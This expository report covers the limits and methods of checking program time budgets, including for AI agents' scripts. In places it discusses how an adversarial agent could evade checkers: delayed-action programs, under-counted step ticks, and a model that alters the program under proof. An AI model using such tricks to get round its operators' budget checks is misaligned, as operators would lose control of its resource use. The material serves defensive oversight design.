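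His conclusion that the obstruction is adversarial rather than typical is reassuring only if nobody is choosing programs to defeat the check. A hostile author could be the agent itself or someone whose planted instructions the agent has read, and could get past a short test with a program much simpler than `contrary`. One of Pérez-Acle's test programs counts down from a number d and then acts, at step 2d + 3. If d is a million, the program breaks no rule for two million steps. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) concludes more generally that no stopping rule can turn an attacker's silence into an assurance of safety. If the safety rule covers only the first T steps, a checker can settle whether the program obeys it by watching all T steps, but that takes as much computation as running them.

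Random programs are also a poor guide to what a well-meaning agent writes. Nearly all of them act within a few dozen steps, and the latest violation in the sample came at step 123. Purposeful programs often do a lot of work first. As a control in another experiment, Pérez-Acle wrote a program that looks for a square number of at least one million, and it took 1,001 steps to act. An agent's script might go through a million database rows before it writes anything, so a 128-step test would reveal very little about it.

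On the other hand, a script like that usually has a loop whose length a static checker can work out from the code and the number of rows. The error rates for random programs could therefore be too low or too high for an agent's code. Those rates also concern forbidden actions rather than time limits. For a time limit, a program still running after 128 steps might stop at step 200 or never, so the short test gives no verdict. To estimate a checker's error rate on agents' code, an operator would need a sample of scripts that agents have written.

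### The time hierarchy and EXPTIME

The diagonal argument for time limits goes back to 1965, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that machines can solve more problems given more time. In its modern form, for any reasonable function f(n), some problem is solvable in time proportional to f(n) log f(n) but not in any time that grows more slowly than f(n). One such problem is essentially the budget question of whether a given machine accepts its input within f(n) steps. The log f(n) factor is the overhead of simulating another machine while counting its steps.

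*A decidable language that is not in P* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives a short proof for the limit 2^n that doesn't require any program to reconstruct its own code. Suppose a polynomial-time checker could tell whether any machine accepts a given input of length n within 2^n steps. We could then build a machine D that reads the code of a machine M, uses the checker to test whether M accepts its own code within the limit, and accepts exactly when the answer is no.

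D also runs in polynomial time, say n^10 steps, which is less than 2^n once n reaches 59. If D's code is shorter than 59 symbols, we can pad it with states that D never enters. When D runs on its own code, it finishes within the limit and accepts exactly if it does not accept. This is a contradiction, so no such checker exists.

*EXPTIME* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, for some polynomial p and inputs of length n. The question "does this program stop within T steps?" is in EXPTIME if T is written in binary, because T is then exponential in the number of its digits. It is also *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that every other problem in the class can be quickly restated as an instance of it. *A complete language for EXPTIME* (2008) gives the essential step, which is to restate any problem that a machine solves in 2^(n^k) steps as the question of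 whether that machine accepts a given input within that many steps. The restated question stays short because the limit takes only n^k + 1 binary digits to write down.

Whether simulating the program counts as fast depends on how the limit T is written, because running time is measured against the length of the input. If T is written as a row of T strokes, the input is as long as the run, and simulation counts as fast. Writing T as a numeral shortens the input without reducing the work of simulation. Operators write limits as numerals, and they want a checker whose running time depends on the length of the program rather than the size of T.

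Completeness also means that an operator can't avoid the problem by keeping the checker's code secret. An author who has never seen the checker can't write `contrary`, but can write a program that works out whether White can force a win from some position in chess on an n × n board, then stops if White can and loops if not. Deciding such positions is also EXPTIME-complete, so a checker that was fast and correct on all these programs would solve n × n chess in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Every checker is therefore slow or wrong on infinitely many of these programs, although the author may not know which.

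### A bound that rests on no conjecture

In October 2026, AI systems overturned several lower bounds that most complexity theorists had believed. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

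OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, lists hardness results that relied on the hypothesis. They may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The same blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) recounts that conjectures about 3SUM and APSP, two problems with well-known polynomial algorithms, were also refuted. People had believed these conjectures partly because many had looked for faster algorithms and failed.

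The lower bound for budget checking is proved, rather than inferred from a failure to find a faster algorithm. Given the code of any faster checker, one can write a program about which that checker gives a wrong answer. No discovery by a person or an AI can therefore overturn the bound. It would hold even if P = NP, because the time hierarchy theorem separates P from EXPTIME either way.

Other budget questions did depend on the hypothesis, such as whether a program exceeds a short limit on at least one of the 2^n inputs of n bits. One can turn any 3-SAT problem into a program that reads n bits and overruns exactly when those bits satisfy the problem's conditions, so the hypothesis implied that checking all inputs takes exponential time. That argument no longer holds, but this does not give operators a fast checker. The new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general, as Computational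 Complexity points out. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store.

The proof of the diagonal bound covers only deterministic checkers, because the adversary must be able to reproduce the checker's verdict. No comparable theorem is known for checkers that use randomness and may err with a small probability on each program.

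The bound also assumes that the checker receives only the program and the limit. If the program comes with a certificate that it meets the limit, the checker need only verify the certificate, which may be much faster than running the program. If every program that meets its limit had a certificate that was both short and quick to check, the budget question would belong to NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have such certificates. Because the question is EXPTIME-complete, NP would then equal EXPTIME. This is unlikely, but Pérez-Acle notes that nobody has ruled it out.

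## Programs that carry a proof of their running time

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an operator can have the program's author find it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes such a system. The operator publishes a policy, and the author sends the program with a proof that it obeys that policy. The operator runs a small checker on the proof, and if the proof is valid, the program can run as often as needed with no further checks.

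### What the author sends and what the operator checks

The policy lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. It also states what the program may assume when it starts and what must be true when it ends. The author sends the compiled code, the proof, and an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. The operator's software reads through the code once and combines it with the invariants into one logical formula, the *verification condition*. If this formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The checker then tests whether the proof proves the formula.

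The software derives the formula from the code it received, so a proof about a different program won't work. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program it received still obeys the policy.

A certificate of running time can take the same form. Suppose a program adds up a list of n numbers and has a budget of 3n + 10 steps. It takes 2 steps to set up, 3 for each turn of its loop, and 2 to leave the loop and return the total. The author supplies the invariant that after i turns, i is at most n and the program has used 3i + 2 steps. The checker has to confirm three things:

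- The invariant is true before the first turn, when i is 0 and the program has used 2 steps.
- If it is true before a turn, it is true after it, because a turn adds 1 to i and 3 to the steps, and the loop only takes another turn if i is less than n.
- The loop ends when i equals n, so the program stops after 3n + 4 steps, which is within the budget.

Checking the proof takes no longer for a list of ten billion numbers than for a list of ten, whereas a trial run on the longer list would take about thirty billion steps.

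Necula's own proofs did not cover running time. His theorem guarantees that a program with a valid proof reads only memory it is allowed to read, and that *if* it stops, it ends in a state that satisfies the policy. A program that loops forever can meet both conditions. He also certified packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether an application should receive it. These did have a limited running time, because Necula allowed them to jump only forwards, so no instruction could run twice.

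Later systems certified resource use. *Resource Bound Certification* (Crary and Weirich, 2000) presents a type system for bounds on running time. *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* (Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that attaches proofs of memory use to programs for phones and smart cards. *Automated Resource Analysis with Coq Proof Objects* (Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues) presents a tool that finds bounds automatically and produces certificates for the proof checker Coq.

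The operator has to trust the checker, the logic in which the proof is written, and the machine that runs the code, but not the author. Aspinall and colleagues point out that the guarantee would hold even if the code and the proof had been typed at random. Necula kept the checker small because the operator has to trust it, and he estimated that a simple version of its core would take only a couple of pages.

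The proof above counts steps in a model of the machine, so the operator has to trust that those counts match the real machine. To turn 3n + 4 steps into a limit in seconds, the operator also needs to know the longest time a step can take, which no proof about the code provides.

The program's author does the hard part, which is finding the invariants and the proof. The author has to do this only once per program, and can use slow analyses or ask a person for help. Necula used a very simple theorem prover for his small examples. He thought that proving finished programs correct in this way was unlikely to work for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would instead produce the proof along with the code. If the author is an AI agent, the agent has to find the invariants and the proof, and the operator's check stays the same.

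### Compliant programs without certificates

Some compliant programs have no certificate, however good their author is at finding proofs. Pérez-Acle shows that a certificate scheme can cover a set of programs exactly when the set is semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and no others. If a program has a certificate, trying every possible text in turn will eventually find it, since each check terminates. Conversely, given a procedure that confirms the programs in the set, the number of steps it takes to confirm a program can serve as that program's certificate, which the checker verifies by running the procedure for that many steps.

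Neither compliance with a bound such as 3n + 10 nor running in polynomial time is semi-decidable, so a sound scheme for either budget misses infinitely many compliant programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to the checker as a list would make compliance semi-decidable.

Given the checker's code, we can write down a program that it misses:

```
def uncertified(text):
    s = start(search, own_code)   # try every text as a certificate
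    for symbol in text:
        s.advance_one_step()
        if s.found:
            while True:
                pass
    return len(text)
```

The search runs the checker on each possible text in turn, to see whether that text is a valid certificate that `uncertified` runs in linear time. On an input of length n, the program runs n steps of this search. If it finds no valid certificate in those steps, it returns n.

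Suppose there is a certificate, and the search takes a million steps to find it. Then `uncertified` loops forever on every input of a million symbols or more, so it does not run in linear time, and the checker has accepted a false certificate. So if the scheme is sound, no certificate exists. The search then never succeeds, and the program does a fixed amount of work for each symbol, so it runs in linear time even though no certificate shows this. The same argument works for an explicit bound such as 50n + 50 steps, as long as the bound allows one turn of the loop per symbol.

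We have just proved that the program is linear, but that proof can't serve as the certificate because it assumes that the scheme is sound. If the scheme could prove its own soundness, the argument would become a valid certificate, the search would eventually find it, and the program would loop. This is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An operator who is confident of the scheme can add its soundness as a new axiom. The stronger scheme then covers `uncertified`, but the new checker has an uncertified program of its own.

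Pérez-Acle used a program like this to show how short the missed programs can be. If a sound scheme's checker is b bits long, the scheme misses a compliant program of b bits plus a constant, and one can compute that program from the checker. He proved this for rules about forbidden actions, secrets and answering requests, not for running time. For a forbidden action, his program searches for a certificate that it is harmless and performs the action if it finds one. This rule sets no time limit, so the search can go on forever, whereas `uncertified` has to spread its search over longer and longer inputs.

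Both programs consist of the checker's code and a fixed wrapper, so the size estimate carries over to running time. A checker only a few pages long therefore misses a program that is not much longer. Pérez-Acle also built such programs for four sound certifiers and confirmed that none certified the program built for it. His result doesn't show that missed programs are common, and nobody would write `uncertified` for a practical task.

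Strong proof systems have this limit too. In *Why the Concept of Computational Complexity is Hard for Verifiable Mathematics*, Hromkovič (2015) considers any formal theory whose proofs an algorithm can check, including the usual axioms of set theory. He proved that infinitely many programs run in polynomial time but cannot be proved to do so within the theory.

His construction starts from a machine M that never halts, although the theory contains no proof of this. Such machines exist, because otherwise one could solve the halting problem by searching through all proofs. On an input of length n, the new program simulates M for n steps. If M has halted by then, the program uses a slow algorithm; otherwise it uses a fast one. Since M never halts, the program is always fast. But the theory contains no proof that the program runs in polynomial time, because such a proof would also prove that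 M never halts.

The two algorithms can solve the same problem. For example, both could sort lists, the fast one by merge sort and the slow one by trying every ordering. The theory then proves that the program always stops and sorts every list correctly, but not that it is fast.

Decades earlier, Juris Hartmanis had studied the difference between meeting a time bound and provably meeting it, in his 1978 monograph *Feasible Computations and Provable Complexity Properties*. In a passage that Akerlind quotes in a thesis on the subject, Hartmanis wrote that results about the complexity of computations "change quite radically" if one considers only properties with formal proofs.

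### Checkers that need no certificate

An operator may prefer a checker that gives a verdict on every program, whether or not the program comes with a certificate. The set of programs that such a checker accepts is decidable. The set of programs with short certificates is also decidable if "short" means, for example, at most a hundred times the length of the program, because one could try every text up to that length.

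Moyen and Simonsen proved that if a decidable set of programs contains every program for one function, it must contain at least one program for every other function. A sound budget checker accepts no program for the function that is undefined everywhere, because those programs never stop. So for every function, however simple, the checker rejects at least one program that computes it.

The rejected programs include fast ones as well as slow ones. Suppose the function returns the length of its input and the budget is linear time. For any machine H, we can write a program that first runs H on an empty tape and then returns the length. If H halts, this adds the same number of steps on every input, so the program runs in linear time. If H never halts, neither does the program. A sound checker that accepted every linear-time program for this function could therefore decide whether any given H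 halts, which is impossible. Moyen and Simonsen's general theorem covers time and space by grouping programs according to more than the function they compute.

Baldan and colleagues showed that a sound checker that always terminates must wrongly reject infinitely many programs. In their setting, any decidable set that contains every program with a certain non-trivial property also contains infinitely many programs without it. The set of programs that such a checker rejects is decidable and contains every program that is too slow, so it also contains infinitely many that are fast enough.

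### Clocked programs

These results are all about particular programs. The program `uncertified` only returns the length of its input, and any programmer could write an easily certified program that does the same. Hromkovič's sorting program computes the same function as merge sort, so an operator who wants a list sorted loses nothing by rejecting it and using merge sort instead.

There is a general way to replace a program with one that is easy to certify. Necula points out that an author can make a proof easier by adding checks to the program, for instance a test before each array access that the position is within the array. For running time, the corresponding addition is a step counter. A *clocked program* counts its own steps and stops when the count reaches the budget:

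```
def clocked(text):
    fuel = 20 * len(text) + 20
    run = start(program, text)
    while fuel > 0 and not run.halted:
        run.advance_one_step()
        fuel -= 1
    if run.halted:
        return run.output
    return "out of time"
```

Each turn of the loop uses one unit of fuel, so the loop runs at most 20n + 20 times, whatever `program` does. The checker only has to recognise the wrapper and read the formula in its first line, so it does not need to analyse `program`.

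Suppose `uncertified` takes 10 steps plus 15 for each input symbol, and we add a clock to it. On an input of 50 symbols, it needs 760 steps and the clock allows 1,020. It also finishes in time on every other input, so the clocked version always returns the same answer as the original. The clocked version hardly needs the certificate that the original lacks, because the clock enforces the limit.

We can also add a clock to Gajser's trap. If the machine H halts after 1,000 steps, the original trap never stops on an input of 2,000 symbols, but the clocked trap stops after 40,020 turns and returns "out of time". The checker can accept the clocked trap without any information about H.

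The same method works for any function that some program computes within T(n) steps, provided that T(n) is easy to compute, as are formulas such as 3n + 10, n² and 2^n. For some contrived bounds, computing T(n) takes more than T(n) steps, so setting the clock would by itself exceed the budget.

The clock slows the program because each turn of the code above tests two conditions and subtracts one from the fuel, in addition to running one step of `program`. If this bookkeeping takes four steps, the clocked program takes about five times as long as the original. Under a hard limit of 5,100 steps, `program` itself would get only about 1,000, and a program that needed all 5,100 would be cut off before it finished. So for an explicit bound, the clock preserves the function only if the operator raises the budget to cover the overhead. For an asymptotic bound, the constant factor makes no difference.

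A Turing machine can reduce this overhead by marking off T(n) cells on an extra tape and moving along them while it does its ordinary work, so the only extra time is spent setting up the tape. A long binary counter is also practical, because counting down to zero changes fewer than two digits per step on average, however large the budget.

Clocked programs also weaken one of Hromkovič's conclusions. He suggests that his theorem helps explain why it is so hard to prove that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. He argues that one can't begin with the set of all polynomial-time programs, because for some programs it can't be proved whether they belong to it. But one could begin with the clocked programs, which are easy to list and include one for every function computable in polynomial time. If no program on this list solves a problem, the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.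 Proving that is still very hard, but not because the programs' running times are unprovable.

A clocked program's certificate guarantees that the program stops within its time limit, but not that it finds an answer by then. A program that returns "out of time" on every input has just as good a certificate as one that always finishes. To know that the fuel is always enough, the operator would have to know that the original program stops within T(n) steps on every input, which is the same undecidable question as before.

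This may be acceptable if the budget only has to limit spending. But Aspinall and colleagues point out that stopping a program at its limit wastes the resources already used to run and monitor it, and that somebody has to write code to recover from the failure. A proof about the original program avoids these problems.

The author also has to choose the limit set in the first line. Choosing it well requires a good estimate of how long the original program takes, and no general method can find a sufficient limit for a program known only to run in polynomial time. If the limit is too low, it cuts off useful work. If it is far too high, the certificate is still valid but does little to protect the operator's budget.

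## How a time bound is derived from code

Several methods give sound time bounds for much ordinary code, though none works on every program. Most start with finding a quantity that decreases as the program runs until it reaches a limit.

### Ranking functions

A *ranking function* assigns an integer to each state of a loop. The integer must be positive at the start of every iteration, and each iteration must lower it by at least one. If it starts at 50, the loop runs at most 50 iterations. For a loop that adds 1 to i while i is less than n, n − i is a ranking function.

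The two conditions catch both faulty loops from the start of the report. In the script that adds 0.1, the obvious candidate is the gap between the total and 100. The gap falls on every turn, but the loop continues after it becomes negative. In the Zune routine, the count of days falls on every turn except in a leap year with exactly 366 days left, and an analyser that checks each branch finds that case without running the code. Changing the first script's test to `a < 100.0` repairs it, because the gap divided by 0.09 and rounded up is then a ranking function. It starts at 1,112, so the loop can take at most 1,112 turns, and it actually takes 1,001.

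Nested loops need one ranking function each. This program counts the pairs of equal items in a list:

```
def equal_pairs(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        j = i + 1
        while j < n:
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                count += 1
            j += 1
        i += 1
    return count
```

Each line counts as one step each time it runs. The outer loop has the ranking function n − i and runs for n iterations. The inner loop has the ranking function n − j, which starts at n − i − 1, so over the whole run it goes through (n − 1) + (n − 2) + ... + 0 = n(n − 1)/2 iterations of at most 4 steps each. The remaining lines, including the last test of each loop, add 4n + 5 steps. The total is at most 2n² + 2n + 5 steps, or 2,002,005 for a list of 1,000 items.

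An automatic tool may calculate this sum less precisely. It can use n as the maximum number of inner-loop iterations, multiply by the n times the program enters that loop, and get 4n² + 4n + 5. This bound is still sound, but it is about twice as large.

The inner loop's bound often depends on variables that earlier code has changed, so the tool has to bound their sizes too. *KoAT* (Lommen, Meyer and Giesl, 2026) describes an analyser that alternates between bounding time and bounding size, using each kind of bound to find the other. In its example, an outer loop counts x down to zero. On each turn, an inner loop starts with a = x and b = 1, and doubles a and triples b for as long as a is greater than b. No ranking function made of linear formulas works for the inner loop, so KoAT solves the loop algebraically. After k turns, a has grown by a factor of 2^k and b by 3^k, so the loop ends once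 1.5^k reaches the starting value of a, which takes about 1.71 log₂ a turns, rounded up. Since a never starts above the original x, the inner loop takes at most x(1.71 log₂ x + 1) turns in all.

Lommen and colleagues print the inner bound as log₂ a + 2, which grows at the right rate but has too small a constant. If a starts at 16, the pair (a, b) goes from (16, 1) through (32, 3) and (64, 9) to (2048, 2187). That takes seven turns, but the formula gives only six. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the loop is logarithmic, but it would matter to an operator who used the formula as an explicit bound.

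Some loops move away from their exit condition before they move towards it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, describe a loop that subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y while x is positive. If x starts at 10 and y at −3, x climbs to 16 before it falls, and the loop ends after ten turns. No single linear formula in x and y is a ranking function for this loop. For example, −y falls on every turn, but it can become negative before the loop ends. Once −y is negative, x falls on every turn, so a ranking function can use −y first and x afterwards. If the parts of such a *multiphase* ranking function are linear, it also gives a bound on the number of turns that is linear in the starting values.

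A proof that a loop stops does not always give a bound on its running time. Suppose a program keeps two counters, a and b. Each turn of the loop either lowers b, or lowers a and reads a new value for b from a file. The program must stop, because a can fall only a finite number of times. How long it takes depends on the numbers in the file. If a starts at 10, a few 20-digit numbers in the file could make the program run for more than 10^20 turns.

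Every deterministic program that stops has a ranking function, namely the number of turns it has left. The difficulty is to find a formula for it that a checker can verify, and for some very short loops nobody knows where to start:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that this loop reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Starting from 27, it takes 111 turns, and n climbs as high as 9,232. A linear formula in n can't be a ranking function, because it would have to fall both when n halves and when n roughly triples. Any ranking function that covered every starting number would prove the conjecture. A sound analyser that can't find one has to reject the loop. But an operator who knows that n starts below a million doesn't need a ranking function, because a computer can try every case in seconds.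 The longest run, from 837,799, takes 524 turns.

### Paying for steps in advance

Multiplying the bounds of nested loops can greatly overestimate the number of steps. Suppose a program handles n requests, each of which puts one item on a stack, and some of which then empty the stack item by item. The program makes at most n removals in total, because each item is added once and can be removed only once. Multiplication gives a bound of n² because there are n requests and a single request may remove as many as n items.

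*Amortised analysis* gets this right by counting an item's removal when the item is added. Adding an item stores one unit, and removing it uses that unit. The units stored in the data at any moment are its *potential*. *Type-Based Analysis of Logarithmic Amortised Complexity* (2021) sets out Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan's version of the method, in which an operation's amortised cost is its actual cost plus the change in potential. Here adding an item has an amortised cost of 1 + 1 = 2 and removing one has an amortised cost of 1 − 1 = 0, so the total for n requests is at most 2n. The potential starts at zero and never becomes negative, so the total actual cost can't exceed the total amortised cost.

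Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost automated this in 2003, at first to bound memory, and Jan Hoffmann and others later extended it to polynomial bounds. In *automatic amortised resource analysis*, the potential is part of a value's type. For example, *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) uses the type L¹(int) for a list of integers with one unit of potential per element. The analyser calculates how many units each list needs.

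Take a function that joins two lists by copying the first onto the front of the second, where x : xs means the list xs with x in front:

```
append([], ys)     = ys
append(x : xs, ys) = x : append(xs, ys)
```

Suppose each copied element uses one unit. The potential that the lists carry is unknown at first, so the analyser uses variables for the units per element: p for the first list, r for the second and q for the result. On the second line, taking x off the first list releases p units. These must cover 1 unit for the copy and the q units that x carries in the result, so p ≥ 1 + q. On the first line the result is ys, so r ≥ q. Finding the smallest numbers that satisfy these linear inequalities is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. If the result needs no potential, then q = 0, p = 1 and r = 0, and the total number of units used is at most the length of the first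 list.

Suppose a program computes `append(append(a, b), c)`. The outer call needs one unit for each element of its first list, which is the result of the inner call. So for the inner call q = 1, which makes p = 2 and r = 1, and the bound is twice the length of a plus the length of b. If the lists have 100, 50 and 10 elements, the bound is 250 units. The inner call copies 100 elements and the outer call copies 150, so the bound is exact.

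The inequalities remain linear even when the potential is a polynomial in the length of the list. Logarithmic bounds, which search trees need, are harder to derive, and the 2021 paper describes its method for them as semi-automated. In either case the analyser tries potential functions of certain shapes. If none of them fits, it produces no bound, even though the program may be fast.

### Bounds that the recipient can check

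Anyone can check a solution for p, q and r by substituting the numbers into the inequalities. The solution to the linear program can therefore serve as the kind of certificate that proof-carrying code requires, and the Coq proofs that Carbonneaux and colleagues' tool produces rely on this check. In Crary and Weirich's system of 2000, the bound is part of the program's type, so the recipient only has to run a type checker.

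*Time credits* do the same job in a logic for reasoning about programs. A credit is the right to take one step. A proof can split credits or pass them on but never copy them, so a proof that a function can run on 3n + 4 credits also proves that it takes at most 3n + 4 steps. People usually write these proofs by hand with a proof assistant, so they can use arguments that no automatic analyser would use. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) mentions proofs by Charguéraud, Pottier and others for union-find, a data structure that merges groups of items and finds which group an item is in. Union-find's amortised time per operation grows so slowly that it is neither a polynomial nor a logarithm.

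The recipient also has to know what the proof counts as a step. *CSLib* (2026), a computer science library for the proof assistant Lean, provides a command called `tick` that adds to a running total, and whoever writes the program decides where to put it. Its merge sort theorem counts only comparisons and gives a bound of n log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up, which is the 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items mentioned earlier. Counting only comparisons is reasonable for studying sorting, but an agent that could place its own ticks could leave them out of a slow loop. An operator should therefore insist on rules for counting steps that the program's author can't change.

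*Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) presents a type system with a different gap. Its typing rules give an abstract bound, but its automated tests measure the size and nesting of the code, and nobody has proved that this measurement stays below the bound. *CrossCheck I* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs. It describes cost bounds for ordinary imperative programs and a certificate checker proved correct in Lean. However, the program that reads the certificate file is unverified, and a time bound still assumes that the machine takes one unit of time for each unit of cost.

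### From steps to seconds

Engineers who build brakes and flight controls have to check that assumption, because their programs must respond within a fixed number of milliseconds. They prove that the programs do so using *worst-case execution time analysis*. It works on the compiled machine code and has three parts: a bound on how many times each loop runs, a model of how long the processor takes to run each section of code, and a search for the slowest path.

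Suppose a program has a set-up block of 20 cycles, a loop test of 5, a fast branch of 15, a slow branch of 40 and a final block of 10, and its loop runs for at most 100 iterations. Each iteration takes one of the two branches, so there are 2^100 paths through 100 iterations, too many to list. The analyser instead treats the number of times each block runs as an unknown. If the fast branch runs f times and the slow one s times, the loop test runs f + s + 1 times, and f + s is at most 100. The analyser then looks for the whole numbers f and s that maximise the total time, a problem called an *integer program*. The maximum is 4,535 cycles, reached when every iteration takes the slow branch. If the analyser can also show that the slow branch runs at most ten times, the bound drops to 2,285 cycles, which is 22.85 microseconds on a processor that runs at 100 million cycles per second.

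Modelling the processor is the difficult part. Reading a number from the cache, a small fast memory, takes a few cycles, while reading it from main memory can take a few hundred. The analyser works out which data must be in the cache at each point of the program and allows for a slow read of anything else. Assuming a slow read isn't always safe, because on some processors a fast read early on can make the whole run slower. For those processors, the analyser has to follow both possibilities.

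On a shared machine, a program's running time depends on more than its code. A program on another core can push data out of a shared cache or occupy the memory bus, and the operating system can suspend a program for any length of time. Work sent to a graphics processor may wait behind other people's jobs, and the chip may slow down when it gets hot. Makers of real-time systems deal with this by choosing simple processors and controlling everything that runs on them. An agent's scripts usually run on rented servers, where the agent's operator can do neither.

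In *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified*, Firsov (2026) timed a data structure that keeps items in order and is designed so that every operation takes a bounded number of steps. With up to 100 million items, inserting one at a random place took 1 microsecond on average, but the slowest insertion in a run took between 4.3 and 20.5 milliseconds. In one of three runs that inserted items close together, a single insertion took 92 milliseconds, about a million times the average for that workload. No insertion in the other two runs took nearly as long. Firsov traced part of the delay to the operating system, where about one in 2,000 first writes to a new page of memory stalled for 0.3 milliseconds. So a program proved to stay within a budget in steps still needs a timer to keep it within a budget in seconds on such a machine.

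### How much code the analysers cover

Researchers test analysers on shared collections of small programs. Lommen and colleagues tested KoAT on two collections of integer programs, which have variables and loops but no data structures such as lists. *Modular Automatic Complexity Analysis of Recursive Integer Programs* (2025) added 45 programs that call themselves. *Targeting Completeness* (2024) reports results for C programs. The table shows the best tool in each test.

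| Programs | Task | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 838 integer programs | Find a time bound | KoAT | 548 (65%) |
| The same and 45 recursive ones | Find a time bound | KoAT | 583 (66%) |
| 539 C programs | Find a time bound | KoAT | 368 (68%) |
| 1,222 integer programs | Decide whether it always stops | T2 | 1,028 (84%) |

The share of solved problems understates how well KoAT does, because some of the programs have no time bound. Another tool proved that 119 of the C programs can run forever, so at most 420 have a bound. KoAT found one for at least 88% of those. It is also quick, averaging 2.8 seconds per success in the first test.

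However, these bounds are weaker than they look. KoAT proved that 402 of the 838 integer programs run in time at most linear in the largest starting value, rather than in the length of the input. A program that counts down from a 20-digit number is linear in this sense, but would run for thousands of years.

Larger programs are harder to analyse. SV-COMP (2026), a yearly competition for software verification tools, set 2,146 termination problems in C. Tools win points for correct answers and lose many more for wrong ones. PROTON came first with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. But on a separate set of 215 problems taken from Linux device drivers, PROTON scored only 37 of a possible 257 points, while UAutomizer scored 201. A ranking on small test programs therefore may not hold for an operator's own code. None of these collections contains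 Python scripts like those agents write, which spend most of their time in library calls. An analyser would need a bound for each library function a script calls before it could bound the script's running time.

Analysers also have bugs. Frohn's slides on the 2026 termination competition, *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), list a faulty termination proof by AProVE and a case in which KoAT and VeryMax contradicted each other and the organisers could not settle which was right. In a third case, two tools disagreed about a time bound, and Frohn judged that KoAT was "presumably" right. A sound method can be implemented incorrectly, which is a good reason to have an analyser produce a certificate and to check it with a smaller program.

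### Guesses and proofs from language models

Language models have become good at predicting whether a program stops. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 2,328 termination problems from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP. They collected 20 predictions per program from each model, drew ten at random, and counted the answer only if all the verdicts among those ten agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 would have come second in the competition, behind PROTON, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. *CWM* (2025) reports about 94% accuracy for two smaller open models on programs translated into Python.

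The models were much worse at giving evidence for their answers. When a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe a cycle of states the program could repeat forever, and a separate tool checked the description. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct "could run forever" answers came with a valid description. The competition format required no evidence for the answer "always stops", which is the answer an operator would rely on. Accuracy also fell as programs grew longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs with several threads.

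A model's prediction that a program stops cannot certify the program without evidence, however accurate the model is on average. The test programs were not written to deceive a model, but an agent's program might be. Even a correct prediction would show only that the program eventually stops, which could happen after it has exceeded the budget.

If the model instead proposes a ranking function and a conventional tool checks it, the model's mistakes can't produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues built a system called RAINFALL that works this way. It marks four places in a program where the model may add code that computes the ranking function and assertions about how its value changes. RAINFALL then runs three checks. The first confirms that the model hasn't altered the original program. In one example, the model replaces x − y with x − 1, which makes a simple ranking function valid,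 but for the wrong program. The second confirms that the assertions cover everything a ranking function has to satisfy, and the third uses UAutomizer to prove that they always hold. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.

For the loop in which x rises before it falls, the model might propose −y followed by x − 2. UAutomizer then finds that this fails when x and y both start at 1, and the model next changes the second part to x. With an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL found verified ranking functions for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON. All 358 were known to terminate and had a single loop, and the method ignores integer overflow, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on whole applications. The starting value of a single verified ranking function also bounds the number of turns.

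Models can also help to write full proofs of running time. Firsov produced his data structure with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra 6, which contributed to the algorithm, the code and about 78,000 lines of Lean. The main theorem on time is that no operation takes more than a fixed number of steps, however many items the structure holds. The proof uses a simple machine whose interpreter counts every instruction as a step, so nobody can leave out a tick by mistake. The machine counts arithmetic as one step regardless of how long the numbers are, which is the same loophole that made even fixed caps undecidable earlier. A second theorem closes it by limiting the length of the numbers. Lean checked the proofs, and Firsov checked by hand what Lean can't, such as whether the theorems state what he meant.

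The proved limit is 1.1 billion steps per operation, about 3,500 times the highest count Firsov measured, which was about 310,000. An operator could trust the theorem completely and still find it useless for setting a budget, because a program that used a thousand times more steps than it should would stay within the limit. Proofs of this sort often accept a much looser bound to keep the argument simple, and Firsov lists a tighter constant as future work.

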